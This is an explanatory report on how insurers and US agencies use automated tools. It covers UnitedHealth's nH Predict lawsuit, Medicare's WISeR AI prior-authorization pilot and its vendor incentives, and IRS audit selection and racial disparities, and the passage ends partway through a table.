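UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, deals with post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. Much of the dispute is about skilled nursing facilities, where people recovering from a fall or a stroke receive daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages post-acute care for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and for some other insurers.

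The tool compares a new patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. It also estimates how much therapy the patient will receive, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the patient's stay. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility, then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Of the two, only the medical director, who must be a physician, can deny care.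 UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators reviewing stays and 122 medical directors.

Even on this account, the tool influences when someone asks whether coverage should end. Suppose a patient needs 25 days of care but the tool estimates 17. If the coordinator schedules the review for day 17 instead of day 25, the insurer has an opportunity to stop paying too early.

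One case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a tool schedules reviews or ends coverage. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a naviHealth document that projected a stay of 16.6 days for a patient admitted in June 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The software might have determined the denial, or it might have prompted a review at which a doctor decided independently. The case predates naviHealth's work for UnitedHealth, which began in July 2019.

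The reported staff targets are stronger evidence of pressure to follow the estimate. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a projection of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target would be looser if it applied to the average across many patients, because short stays could offset long ones. Even then, a coordinator who kept approving extra days for slow-healing patients would risk missing it, so referring those cases to a medical director would be safer for the coordinator.

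### UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rates

The Senate Subcommittee's majority staff obtained figures from UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, on initial denials of prior authorization requests from Medicare Advantage members. Insurers do not normally publish such figures.

| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
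| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Most of the rise in post-acute denials came after 2020, when the rate was 10.9%. Insurers report only the overall denial rate, which barely changed, so the public could not have seen the rise.

These figures do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. They count requests for admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about how long patients could stay. The Senate Subcommittee found a January 2022 presentation in which a naviHealth coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare replied that the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. In court, UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization reviews since May 2023. That wording suggests they used it for some part before then, though the company says its medical directors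 never relied on it to deny a request.

In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare also tested a model that approved some requests automatically and held others for staff to review. Minutes of a committee meeting record that cases moved faster and denials increased, and attribute the increase to evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. This explanation is reasonable, but denials would also increase if the tool mostly pointed reviewers to reasons for refusal, and the minutes do not show which happened. The Subcommittee's staff call the insurers' denial data troubling regardless of whether predictive technology or human discretion was responsible, but they do not conclude that nH Predict made the denials.

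### The state of the lawsuits

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. They want to represent everyone in its Medicare Advantage plans who lost benefits in this way.

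In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaces them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could therefore win without the court deciding how many denials were medically wrong.

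The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, gave the plaintiffs access to much of what an outsider would need to examine the doctors' role. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about the tool's purpose and design, including whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and about how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also produce performance evaluations and pay records for the coordinators and medical directors, which could confirm or refute the reported 1% target. The court did not require the company to disclose the source code or the data and rules behind the tool. The court said that whether nH Predict decides coverage is a question for later in the case.

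In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs say it has waited too long. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to approve their class, the group they would represent. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

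On 30 October 2026, members of Cigna's health plans asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people in their suit against the company, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). They allege that Cigna unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims. Cigna acknowledges that PxDx approves claims automatically, but disputes that its doctors reject the others without examining them. UnitedHealth acknowledges that its coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates and plan for patients' discharge, but denies that anyone uses it to refuse coverage. Some lawmakers and regulators have already set rules on who may deny a claim, without waiting for the verdicts.

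### The 90% figure

The 90% error rate that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that insurers reversed about 90% of the denials that were appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and those reversals are almost no evidence of how many of the 9,980 unappealed denials were wrong.

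The 0.2% figure may not describe nH Predict's patients. PBS cites the same percentage from federal data on more than 49 million health insurance denials in 2021. Appeals are much more common in Medicare Advantage. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

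Even at that higher appeal rate, most denials have no appeal result to show whether they were correct. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients appeal 1,200, and the insurer reverses 90% of those, or 1,080. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was sound, the overall error rate would still depend on how many of the 8,800 unappealed denials were wrong.

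| Share of unappealed denials that are wrong | Wrong denials, unappealed | Wrong denials, total | Error rate for all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 1,520 | 15% |
| 50% | 4,400 | 5,480 | 55% |
| 90% | 7,920 | 9,000 | 90% |

All three rows have the same 90% reversal rate. This equals the overall error rate only if people who appeal are as likely to have been wrongly denied as people who don't. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the overall error rate lower than 90%. But illness and confusing letters stop people from appealing, however strong their case. Someone recovering from a stroke may be less able to appeal than a doctor disputing a $350 bill.

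In the actual 2023 figures, about 307,000 of the 3.2 million denials were reversed. By the same reasoning, the error rate was between about 10%, if every unappealed denial was correct, and about 98%, if they were all wrong.

Narrowing that range requires examining denials that patients did not appeal. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this with a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and concluded that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, as the Senate Subcommittee recounts. An error rate near 13% is compatible with an 80% reversal rate on appeal. Applied to 2023, it would mean about 416,000 wrong denials, not many more than the number reversed on appeal. But the 13% figure is only a rough guide to nH Predict, because it covers many kinds of care, and the inspector general found that post-acute stays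 were among the requests insurers were most likely to deny wrongly.

A reversal can also have causes other than a mistake by the tool. The facility may have sent a missing document, or a person may have misread the file. KFF, a health policy research organisation, points out that insurers may prefer to reverse a denial themselves. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's star rating, the government's public score of its quality.

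None of these explanations makes a very high reversal rate reassuring. If the first reviewer lacked a document, the insurer could have asked for it before denying the claim. If the insurer reversed a denial to avoid independent review, it had little confidence in its decision. Until the reversal, the patient had to wait, pay or go without care.

Reversal rates are especially high for nursing care. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the inspector general found that patients eventually won approval in about 95% of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays, and that plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had processed. Initial denials that are almost always reversed on appeal are unreliable, which matters because most patients do not appeal. But the small gap between the two rates is weak evidence against nH Predict in particular, and suggests a more general problem with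 how insurers review nursing care. After the inspector general's reports, senators demanded records from UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

Comparisons with other kinds of denial need more caution. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited an 80% reversal rate for prior authorization denials and suggested that if Cigna's rates were similar, PxDx might be leaving patients with bills their insurance should cover. The rates may not be similar, because PxDx deals with inexpensive tests that patients have already had.

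An insurer can also lower its reversal rate without treating most patients any better. In December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify post-acute cases that patients were likely to appeal. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The Senate Subcommittee suspected them of targeting likely appeals instead of wrongful denials in general. Suppose the insurer in the example above predicts 1,000 of the 1,080 successful appeals and approves those requests at the start. Patients then file only 200 appeals and win 80, so the reversal rate falls from 90% to 40%. Those 1,000 patients are better off, but the insurer has corrected none of the wrong denials among the 8,800 people who never appeal.

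Reviewing a random sample of 400 unappealed denials would avoid this problem and give an error rate accurate to within about five percentage points. At an hour per case, the review would take 400 hours, or a little over three hours for each of naviHealth's 122 medical directors. Outside doctors who had not seen the tool's estimate would be more credible reviewers.

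## Medicare's AI-assisted prior authorization pilot

Traditional Medicare had seldom required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing it for a short list of procedures in six states, with technology companies doing the reviews. CMS calls the pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model and plans to run it until the end of 2031.

CMS gave its reasons for the pilot in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). It cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful, and another that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on low-value services, which offer patients little or no benefit or carry risks that outweigh the benefit. Private Medicare Advantage plans already require prior authorization for many more services, often with the help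 of AI, and CMS wanted to see whether their methods would work in traditional Medicare.

The official notice (CMS, 2025) listed 15 kinds of service. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the pilot covers 13 of them. They include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, several implanted nerve stimulators, and surgery to fuse bones in the neck. CMS looked for services that were not urgent, had published coverage rules and cost more than the review. It also favoured some because software could approve them with less manual work.

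Each state has one vendor. WEDI (2025), a health data industry group, reported that CMS assigned Cohere Health to Texas, Genzeon to New Jersey, Humata Health to Oklahoma and Innovaccer to Ohio. Virtix Health reviews requests in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

### Two routes to a decision

A pain clinic in Ohio that wants to give a Medicare patient a spinal injection can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and wait to see whether Medicare pays.

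A clinic that seeks prior authorization sends the request and supporting records to Innovaccer, either directly or through the Medicare Administrative Contractor. Innovaccer's software and clinicians compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient (*WISeR Participant Guide*, 2026). An approval lasts 120 days. Medicare then pays the claim if the clinic bills correctly and the records support the claim.

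If Innovaccer refuses the request, the clinic can add documents and resubmit it as often as it likes. When resubmitting, the clinic can also ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. It can't appeal yet, because Medicare's appeal rights begin with a denied claim. To get one, the clinic would have to warn the patient that Medicare was unlikely to pay, give the injection, bill for it and receive the certain denial.

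Appeals are therefore an even weaker check in the pilot than in Medicare Advantage, where a patient can appeal the refusal itself. If neither the doctor nor the patient will risk the cost of the procedure, there is no claim to appeal, and a wrong refusal never appears in the appeal figures.

If the clinic treats the patient without requesting prior authorization, the contractor holds the claim and Innovaccer asks for the medical record. The clinic has 45 days to send it, and Innovaccer then has three days to decide. If the clinic sends nothing, the contractor denies the claim. Prior authorization is therefore voluntary, and a clinic that skips it avoids the wait before treatment. But its claim is still reviewed, and it may not be paid for care it has already given.

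CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal of a prior authorization request, but not the approvals. According to a CMS fact sheet, these clinicians work for the vendors. They must carry out a medical review and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's rules. CMS's guide sets deadlines for vendors' decisions but no minimum time for reading a record. It also does not require clinicians to reach their own view before they see the tool's output, although experiments have found that people often fail to catch a tool's errors.

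### What a refusal earns

The contractors that normally check Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews. CMS pays the WISeR vendors a share of what Medicare does not spend. For each refused request that stands, the payment is

payment = B × (1 − d) × r × q

*B* is the benchmark, the average amount that Medicare recently paid in that area for a visit that included the service. It includes most other items billed at the same visit but excludes the patient's share. The discount, *d*, is the proportion of such claims that contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since Medicare would have saved that money without the pilot. The vendor's share is *r*, and *q* is an adjustment for quality.

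Sources differ on the vendor's share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, put it at up to 20% in a statement quoted by Courthouse News, while CMS's May 2026 guide sets it at 25%. CMS revised its payment method in December 2025, so the lower figure may come from an earlier version.

The vendor earns nothing for a refusal if the clinic resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, or if an appeal later overturns the refusal. If CMS has already paid, it takes the money back. CMS pays only once for the same patient, service and clinic within the 120 days, however many times the vendor refuses.

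The quality adjustment is supposed to stop vendors from refusing too many requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes regular audits of whether decisions follow Medicare's rules, along with checks on speed. But according to EFF, which obtained CMS's internal guide to the scoring, a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

A hypothetical example shows what this arrangement rewards. A vendor receives 10,000 requests, of which 2,000 do not meet Medicare's rules. Its tool flags all 2,000 improper requests and 2,000 proper ones. The benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 3%, so the vendor earns $242.50 for each refusal that stands, before any quality cut. In one scenario, the vendor's clinicians read every flagged request carefully and approve the 2,000 proper ones. In the other, they confirm every flag. Half of the clinics whose proper requests were refused then resubmit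 them and win, and the other half give up. CMS's auditors notice the errors and impose the full 10% quality cut.

| | Careful review | Every flag confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Refusals later reversed | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refusals that earn a payment | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Payment for each | $242.50 | $218.25 |
| Total | $485,000 | $654,750 |

The vendor makes about $170,000 more by confirming every flag, and 1,000 patients with a valid request go without the procedure. To cancel that gain, either CMS would have to cut payments by a third or clinics would have to overturn about 89% of the wrong refusals.

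CMS argues that the vendor has a reason to get the first decision right because it must bear the cost of every resubmission. That is true, but the vendor also pays for careful reading. Reviewing the 4,000 flagged requests at 20 minutes each takes 1,333 hours. A clinician who spends one minute on each needs 67 hours, and reviewing the 1,000 resubmissions at 20 minutes each adds 333, so the careless vendor still saves more than 900 hours.

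The example leaves out CMS's stronger penalties. The agency can withhold payment altogether or remove a vendor from the pilot, and losing a six-year programme might outweigh a gain of $170,000. The formula is therefore evidence of the vendors' incentives but not of their conduct. Paying contractors only for their costs, however, gives them little financial reason to look hard for waste.

A vendor may also refuse a request because it contains technical errors, regardless of whether the patient needs the treatment. The vendor appears to earn the same fee for that refusal if the clinic never corrects the errors.

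The exemption rule also gives vendors a reason to refuse requests. CMS lets a clinic skip review if it has made at least ten requests and the vendor has approved 90% of them or more, and it told vendors to prepare the first exemptions for July 2026. A vendor that refuses more requests exempts fewer clinics and keeps more of its paying business, because CMS pays nothing for refusing an exempt clinic's requests. Vendors may set a threshold lower than 90%, but they have no financial reason to.

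### What the released records show

EFF asked CMS for its WISeR records and sued in March 2026 to get them. It published about 1,000 pages on 8 September with an introductory article, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). It published more than 800 further pages on 27 October with *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). EFF opposes the way CMS has set up the pilot, but the records are mostly CMS's letters and status reports from its contractors.

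They show that vendors missed the three-day limit on many requests in the first months. One request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS also wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March. The table follows Hanson's account of these letters in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

| Vendor | Date of letter | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
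|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February | None released |
| Zyter (Arizona) | 27 February | No decision letters sent to clinics or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
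| Virtix (Washington) | 17 March | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

Zyter added that its problems had not affected the clinical review. Even if that is true, a clinic that never receives the decision can't treat the patient with confidence or correct the request.

Virtix raises the most serious questions. In the first three months it refused more requests than it approved, and together with one other vendor it refused more than 20,000. Health Care Uncovered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* puts the approval rate of one contractor in Washington at 47% up to 30 March. That low rate doesn't establish that the refusals were wrong. A careless tool could explain it, but CMS chose these services because it suspected widespread misuse, and clinics new to the process may have left out required documents.

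CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missed deadlines, according to Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) also notes that CMS's findings did not concern the accuracy of Virtix's AI. CMS had already asked about the pattern of refusals before it issued the order. Lateness is much easier to prove than a wrong refusal, because it takes only two dates, whereas finding a wrong refusal requires someone to read the medical record.

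About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software would not be complete or fully tested in time. It blamed changing requirements and too little time to test the system with clinics. CMS kept to the launch date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". A status report from April still listed unfinished features. It is unclear how long the automatic approvals lasted.

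Under this arrangement, neither a working tool nor a person checked whether the requests met Medicare's rules, which can look harmless because nobody complains about an approval. If 2,000 of 10,000 requests were improper, as in the example above, Medicare would have agreed in advance to pay for all 2,000. Innovaccer would not have broken the rule on clinicians, which applies only to refusals. It would also have earned nothing from the approvals, so the payment formula cannot explain them. The simpler explanation is that CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, before one of its vendors had a finished product.

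Unless Innovaccer left out the months with automatic approvals when it calculated approval rates, a clinic could also have earned an exemption with requests that nobody examined.

Automatic approval did not guarantee a quick answer either. In a March survey of Ohio providers, one reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that a clinic must put on its claim. Others described patients crying in pain while they waited. The survey was a feedback form, so it probably overrepresents people with a grievance, but providers elsewhere had similar complaints. Hanson reports that Washington's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks, whereas patients had previously had the procedure itself within about two weeks.

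Tahir describes how the new process affected Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma who had travelled to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. In February the clinic told him he needed approval first. He had to make the trip again about a month later, which brought the driving for one injection to ten hours.

### Fewer procedures in the pilot states

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first estimate of the pilot's effect on care in a research letter in the medical journal JAMA on 26 October 2026. They counted how often traditional Medicare patients received the listed services each month, using a database of electronic health records covering more than 310 million patients.

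Neprash and Barnett used a method called difference-in-differences to separate the pilot's effect from other changes in 2026. They measured the change in the six pilot states between 2024–2025 and the first half of 2026, then subtracted the change over the same period in the rest of the country. If injections fell from 1,000 a month to 830 in a pilot state and from 1,000 to 980 elsewhere, the method would attribute 150 of the monthly drop of 170 to the pilot. This is right only if the pilot states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others.

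Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the remaining services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The published changes, about 110 fewer injections and 56 fewer other procedures a month, imply a combined fall of roughly 16%. Some reports give about 20% for the whole list, but injections, which fell by less, are by far the most common service on it.

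The researchers also checked procedures that CMS had planned to include but left out, and found no real drop, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. A wider change in the pilot states, such as a shortage of pain specialists, would probably have reduced those procedures too. This comparison and the size of the drop in the included procedures are good evidence that the pilot caused most of that drop. The estimate covers only six pilot states, and only hospitals and clinics whose records are in the database. Independent pain clinics that use other software may have reacted differently.

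How the pilot reduced care is less clear. Vendors may have refused requests, answers may have come late, or doctors may have decided that asking was not worth the trouble. Counts of refusals omit care that doctors never request, so this study is more informative than the vendors' own approval rates. The gap for injections narrowed from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three. This could reflect a backlog clearing, with some postponed injections taking place in the spring, or clinics learning which documents to send. For the other services, the gap narrowed only from 21% to 18%, so delay alone is less likely to explain it.

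These results do not show whether patients were better or worse off, because the study counted procedures and did not compare each patient's condition with Medicare's rules. Neprash said that the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". The 15% drop could have spared patients useless injections and saved public money, or it could have left people in pain without injections they needed.

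Answering that question would take a different kind of study, such as one in which doctors who did not know the vendor's decision read the records of patients it refused and judged whether each request met the rules. CMS has discussed tracking what happens to patients afterwards, including whether they turn to surgery or new pain medication and whether more of them go to emergency departments or die. It has promised an independent evaluation, which could draw on both kinds of evidence.

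### CMS's defence

CMS denies that it has handed care decisions to software. Its main safeguard is that a licensed clinician must review every refusal. The others are unlimited resubmissions, audits and the recovery of payments after a successful appeal. The pilot also leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, so a patient who was entitled to an injection in 2025 is still formally entitled to it.

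The agency can also cite its record with prior authorization. After it introduced the requirement for certain hospital outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and vein treatments, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell by nearly a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. A separate programme for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips reduced spending without any measured increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The ambulance result is evidence that Medicare can require approval in advance and refuse some requests without harming patients overall. But Medicare's regular contractors made those decisions, and their income did not depend on how much they refused, so the result does not test the link between income and refusals that critics of WISeR object to most.

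When vendors fell short, CMS set deadlines and demanded fixes in its letters, and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anybody lost necessary care. They do show that the agency could detect late decisions and missing letters within weeks, but there is no comparable evidence yet that it can detect wrong decisions.

Critics consider the clinician requirement too weak. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, EFF argues that a human in the loop is "probably not enough", because the protection depends on whether that person has time to evaluate the request and authority to override the tool. The vendors' fee creates another problem, since even a clinician with enough time works for a company that loses money whenever she clears a flagged request.

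### Congress and the future of the pilot

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that CMS's launch document in effect "transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the vendors. That finding is in tension with CMS's account. GAO also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress for review before it took effect. GAO objected on grounds of procedure and legal authority, not the quality of the vendors' decisions.

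Opponents in Congress have tried twice to end the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and the temporary spending law Congress passed in its place left the pilot running. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, to repeal the pilot.

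The temporary law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill gives opponents another chance. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. The Senate vote split by party, but the House committee's vote suggests that some Republicans also have doubts about the pilot.

CMS's request for applications left room to expand the pilot to more companies, regions and services in later years. An internal planning document from June 2025, among the records EFF obtained, listed air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and medicines without publicly available coverage rules as possible additions. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the pilot, told KFF Health News in June 2026 that the agency was not considering changes to the list of services at that time.

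Those ideas would depart from the reasoning behind the first list, for which CMS chose services where a delay would do little harm. The planning document describes some of the possible additions as needing decisions on a "more urgent or emergent basis". A delay of several weeks is bad for a patient with back pain and could be much worse for one with cancer. For medicines without public coverage rules, neither the clinic nor an outside auditor could check a refusal against a published standard.

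### How accurate the tools are

Neither CMS nor the vendors have published how often the tools are right. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the vendors' technology for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. EFF's list of the records released so far includes the vendors' contracts, applications from 66 companies, weekly status reports and a guide to how CMS audits decisions, but no tool tests or audit results. CMS is still releasing records, so such tests may exist.

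There is also no published figure for how often clinicians overrule the tools, and CMS may not have one. In its request for applications, the agency listed data that vendors might have to report, including the number of approvals and refusals, the time taken and how often a vendor reversed its own refusal after a resubmission. All of these describe the vendor's final decision rather than what the tool recommended before a clinician looked at the case. For claims reviewed after treatment, the vendor must send the contractor a log of its medical review, but it is unclear whether the log includes the tool's recommendation.

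With that one extra piece of data, CMS could tell apart the two versions of the invented vendor, because the careful clinicians overruled half of the tool's 4,000 flags and the careless ones overruled none. With a real vendor, as with the Spanish police and VioGén, a low overrule rate could also mean that the tool was good, so CMS would still need outside clinicians to check samples of both refusals and approvals.

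## How the US tax agency selects returns for audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits a small number of returns at random every year, so it can check returns that its software does not select. CMS has not published any check of the requests that the pilot's tools approved. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the IRS's random audits to investigate why the agency audited Black taxpayers far more often than others, even though it does not record taxpayers' race.

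The IRS audited about 0.3% of individual returns for tax year 2021, according to Sahadi (2026) in *What are your chances of being audited*. In recent years, it has conducted about 70% of its audits by mail.

### From a tax return to an audit letter

The best-documented part of the system deals with refundable credits, which the government pays out even when they exceed the tax a person owes. The largest is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which goes to working people on low and middle incomes and varies with income and number of children. Officials estimate that improper payments make up around a quarter of the EITC total, and many observers blame complicated rules about who may claim a child.

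GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes how the IRS chooses most of these audits. Staff first use a planning model to decide how many audits of each type to run each month with the examiners available. The Dependent Database then applies a set of rules to the returns. It compares the children claimed with a federal registry of child support and custody orders, and with Social Security records that link children to their parents, and flags returns that conflict with those records. A second model, trained on past audits, gives each flagged return a risk score. The IRS then automatically opens audits, starting with the highest scores, until it has filled its quota, and no examiner reviews the selection.

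GAO found a flaw in the scoring model that the IRS used until 2024. The score depended on the number of rules a return triggered and the model's confidence in each, so a return could trigger every rule that another did, plus several more, and still get a lower score. Averaging would have this effect, for example. A return that triggers one rule with a value of 90 scores 90, but triggering a second rule with a value of 60 lowers the score to 75.

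The IRS sends the selected taxpayer a letter asking for proof, such as documents showing that a child lives with them. In most of these audits, it holds back the credit until the case closes. If the taxpayer does not reply by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the credit. From 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the audits chosen through the Dependent Database ended because the taxpayer never replied. As with Michigan's fraud findings, failing to reply counts against the person, although a taxpayer can appeal within the IRS or go to court.

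Examiners probably do very little before a taxpayer replies, though GAO does not describe how much. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of auditing an EITC return without substantial business income at $23.09 in staff pay, which is unlikely to cover much more than an hour of work. That average includes cases where somebody had to read the taxpayer's documents.

Unanswered letters also make the selection look more accurate. The IRS judges the Dependent Database mainly by its no-change rate, which is the share of audits that leave the return as it was. It counts unanswered letters as changes. Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 people, and 100 prove that their returns were correct while 300 never reply. The no-change rate is 10%. If half of the people who didn't reply had also filed correct returns, 25% of the audited returns would have been correct.

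GAO warns that because the IRS plans new audits from past results, the agency could select people who tend not to reply instead of people who have made mistakes. IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest that many of the taxpayers who did not reply were entitled to the credit, though they accepted that some probably were. The officials had also found that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to reply.

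### What the ranking is for

The IRS also has to decide whether to rank returns by the chance of an error or by the expected dollars of error. Suppose return A has a 90% chance of containing a $1,000 error, and return B has a 20% chance of containing a $20,000 error. The IRS would audit A first if it ranked by chance, but B first if it ranked by expected dollars, because B's expected error is $4,000 and A's is $900. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Emily Black, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) describes the IRS's models as historically predicting whether a taxpayer had misreported, which ranks returns by the chance of an error.

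The IRS can also choose to count only some kinds of error. Suppose the taxpayer who filed return A may have claimed a child who does not qualify, and the taxpayer who filed return B may have hidden business income. Hiding that income would have left $18,000 in tax unpaid and made the taxpayer's income look low enough to claim $2,000 in credits. If the IRS ranks the returns by expected dollars of wrongly claimed credits, A comes to $900 and B to only $400, so the IRS audits A. The predictions about both returns are the same in all three rankings.

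### Who the software selected

Elzayn and colleagues, who included IRS and Treasury staff, studied 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the odds before considering names or neighbourhood are roughly 0.14 to 1. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are two and a half times as likely to live in that neighbourhood, the odds become 0.14 × 3 × 2 × 2.5, or about 2 to 1, which is a probability of about two-thirds.

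This calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is unlikely to be strictly true. The researchers therefore checked their probabilities against about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records, most of which included self-reported race, and found the probabilities reasonably accurate.

They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts a person with a two-thirds probability of being Black as two-thirds of a Black taxpayer and one-third of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so it tends to understate the gap. The second fits a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, then compares the two ends of the line. It tends to overstate the gap, because people with the highest probabilities may also have lower incomes or other characteristics that make an audit more likely. The voter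 records supported both expectations, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

The first method gives an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers, 2.9 times the 0.43% rate for everyone else. The second method gives a ratio of 4.7. The researchers found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

In the researchers' main breakdown, only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. Over two-thirds comes from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants, though the exact share depends on how it is calculated. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants.

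To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same number of EITC returns. They used nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014, in which the IRS had established what each taxpayer owed. Two of the rules rank returns by the errors the audits found, which no agency could know in advance. The other two use a model's predictions.

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audit |
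|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | n/a |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
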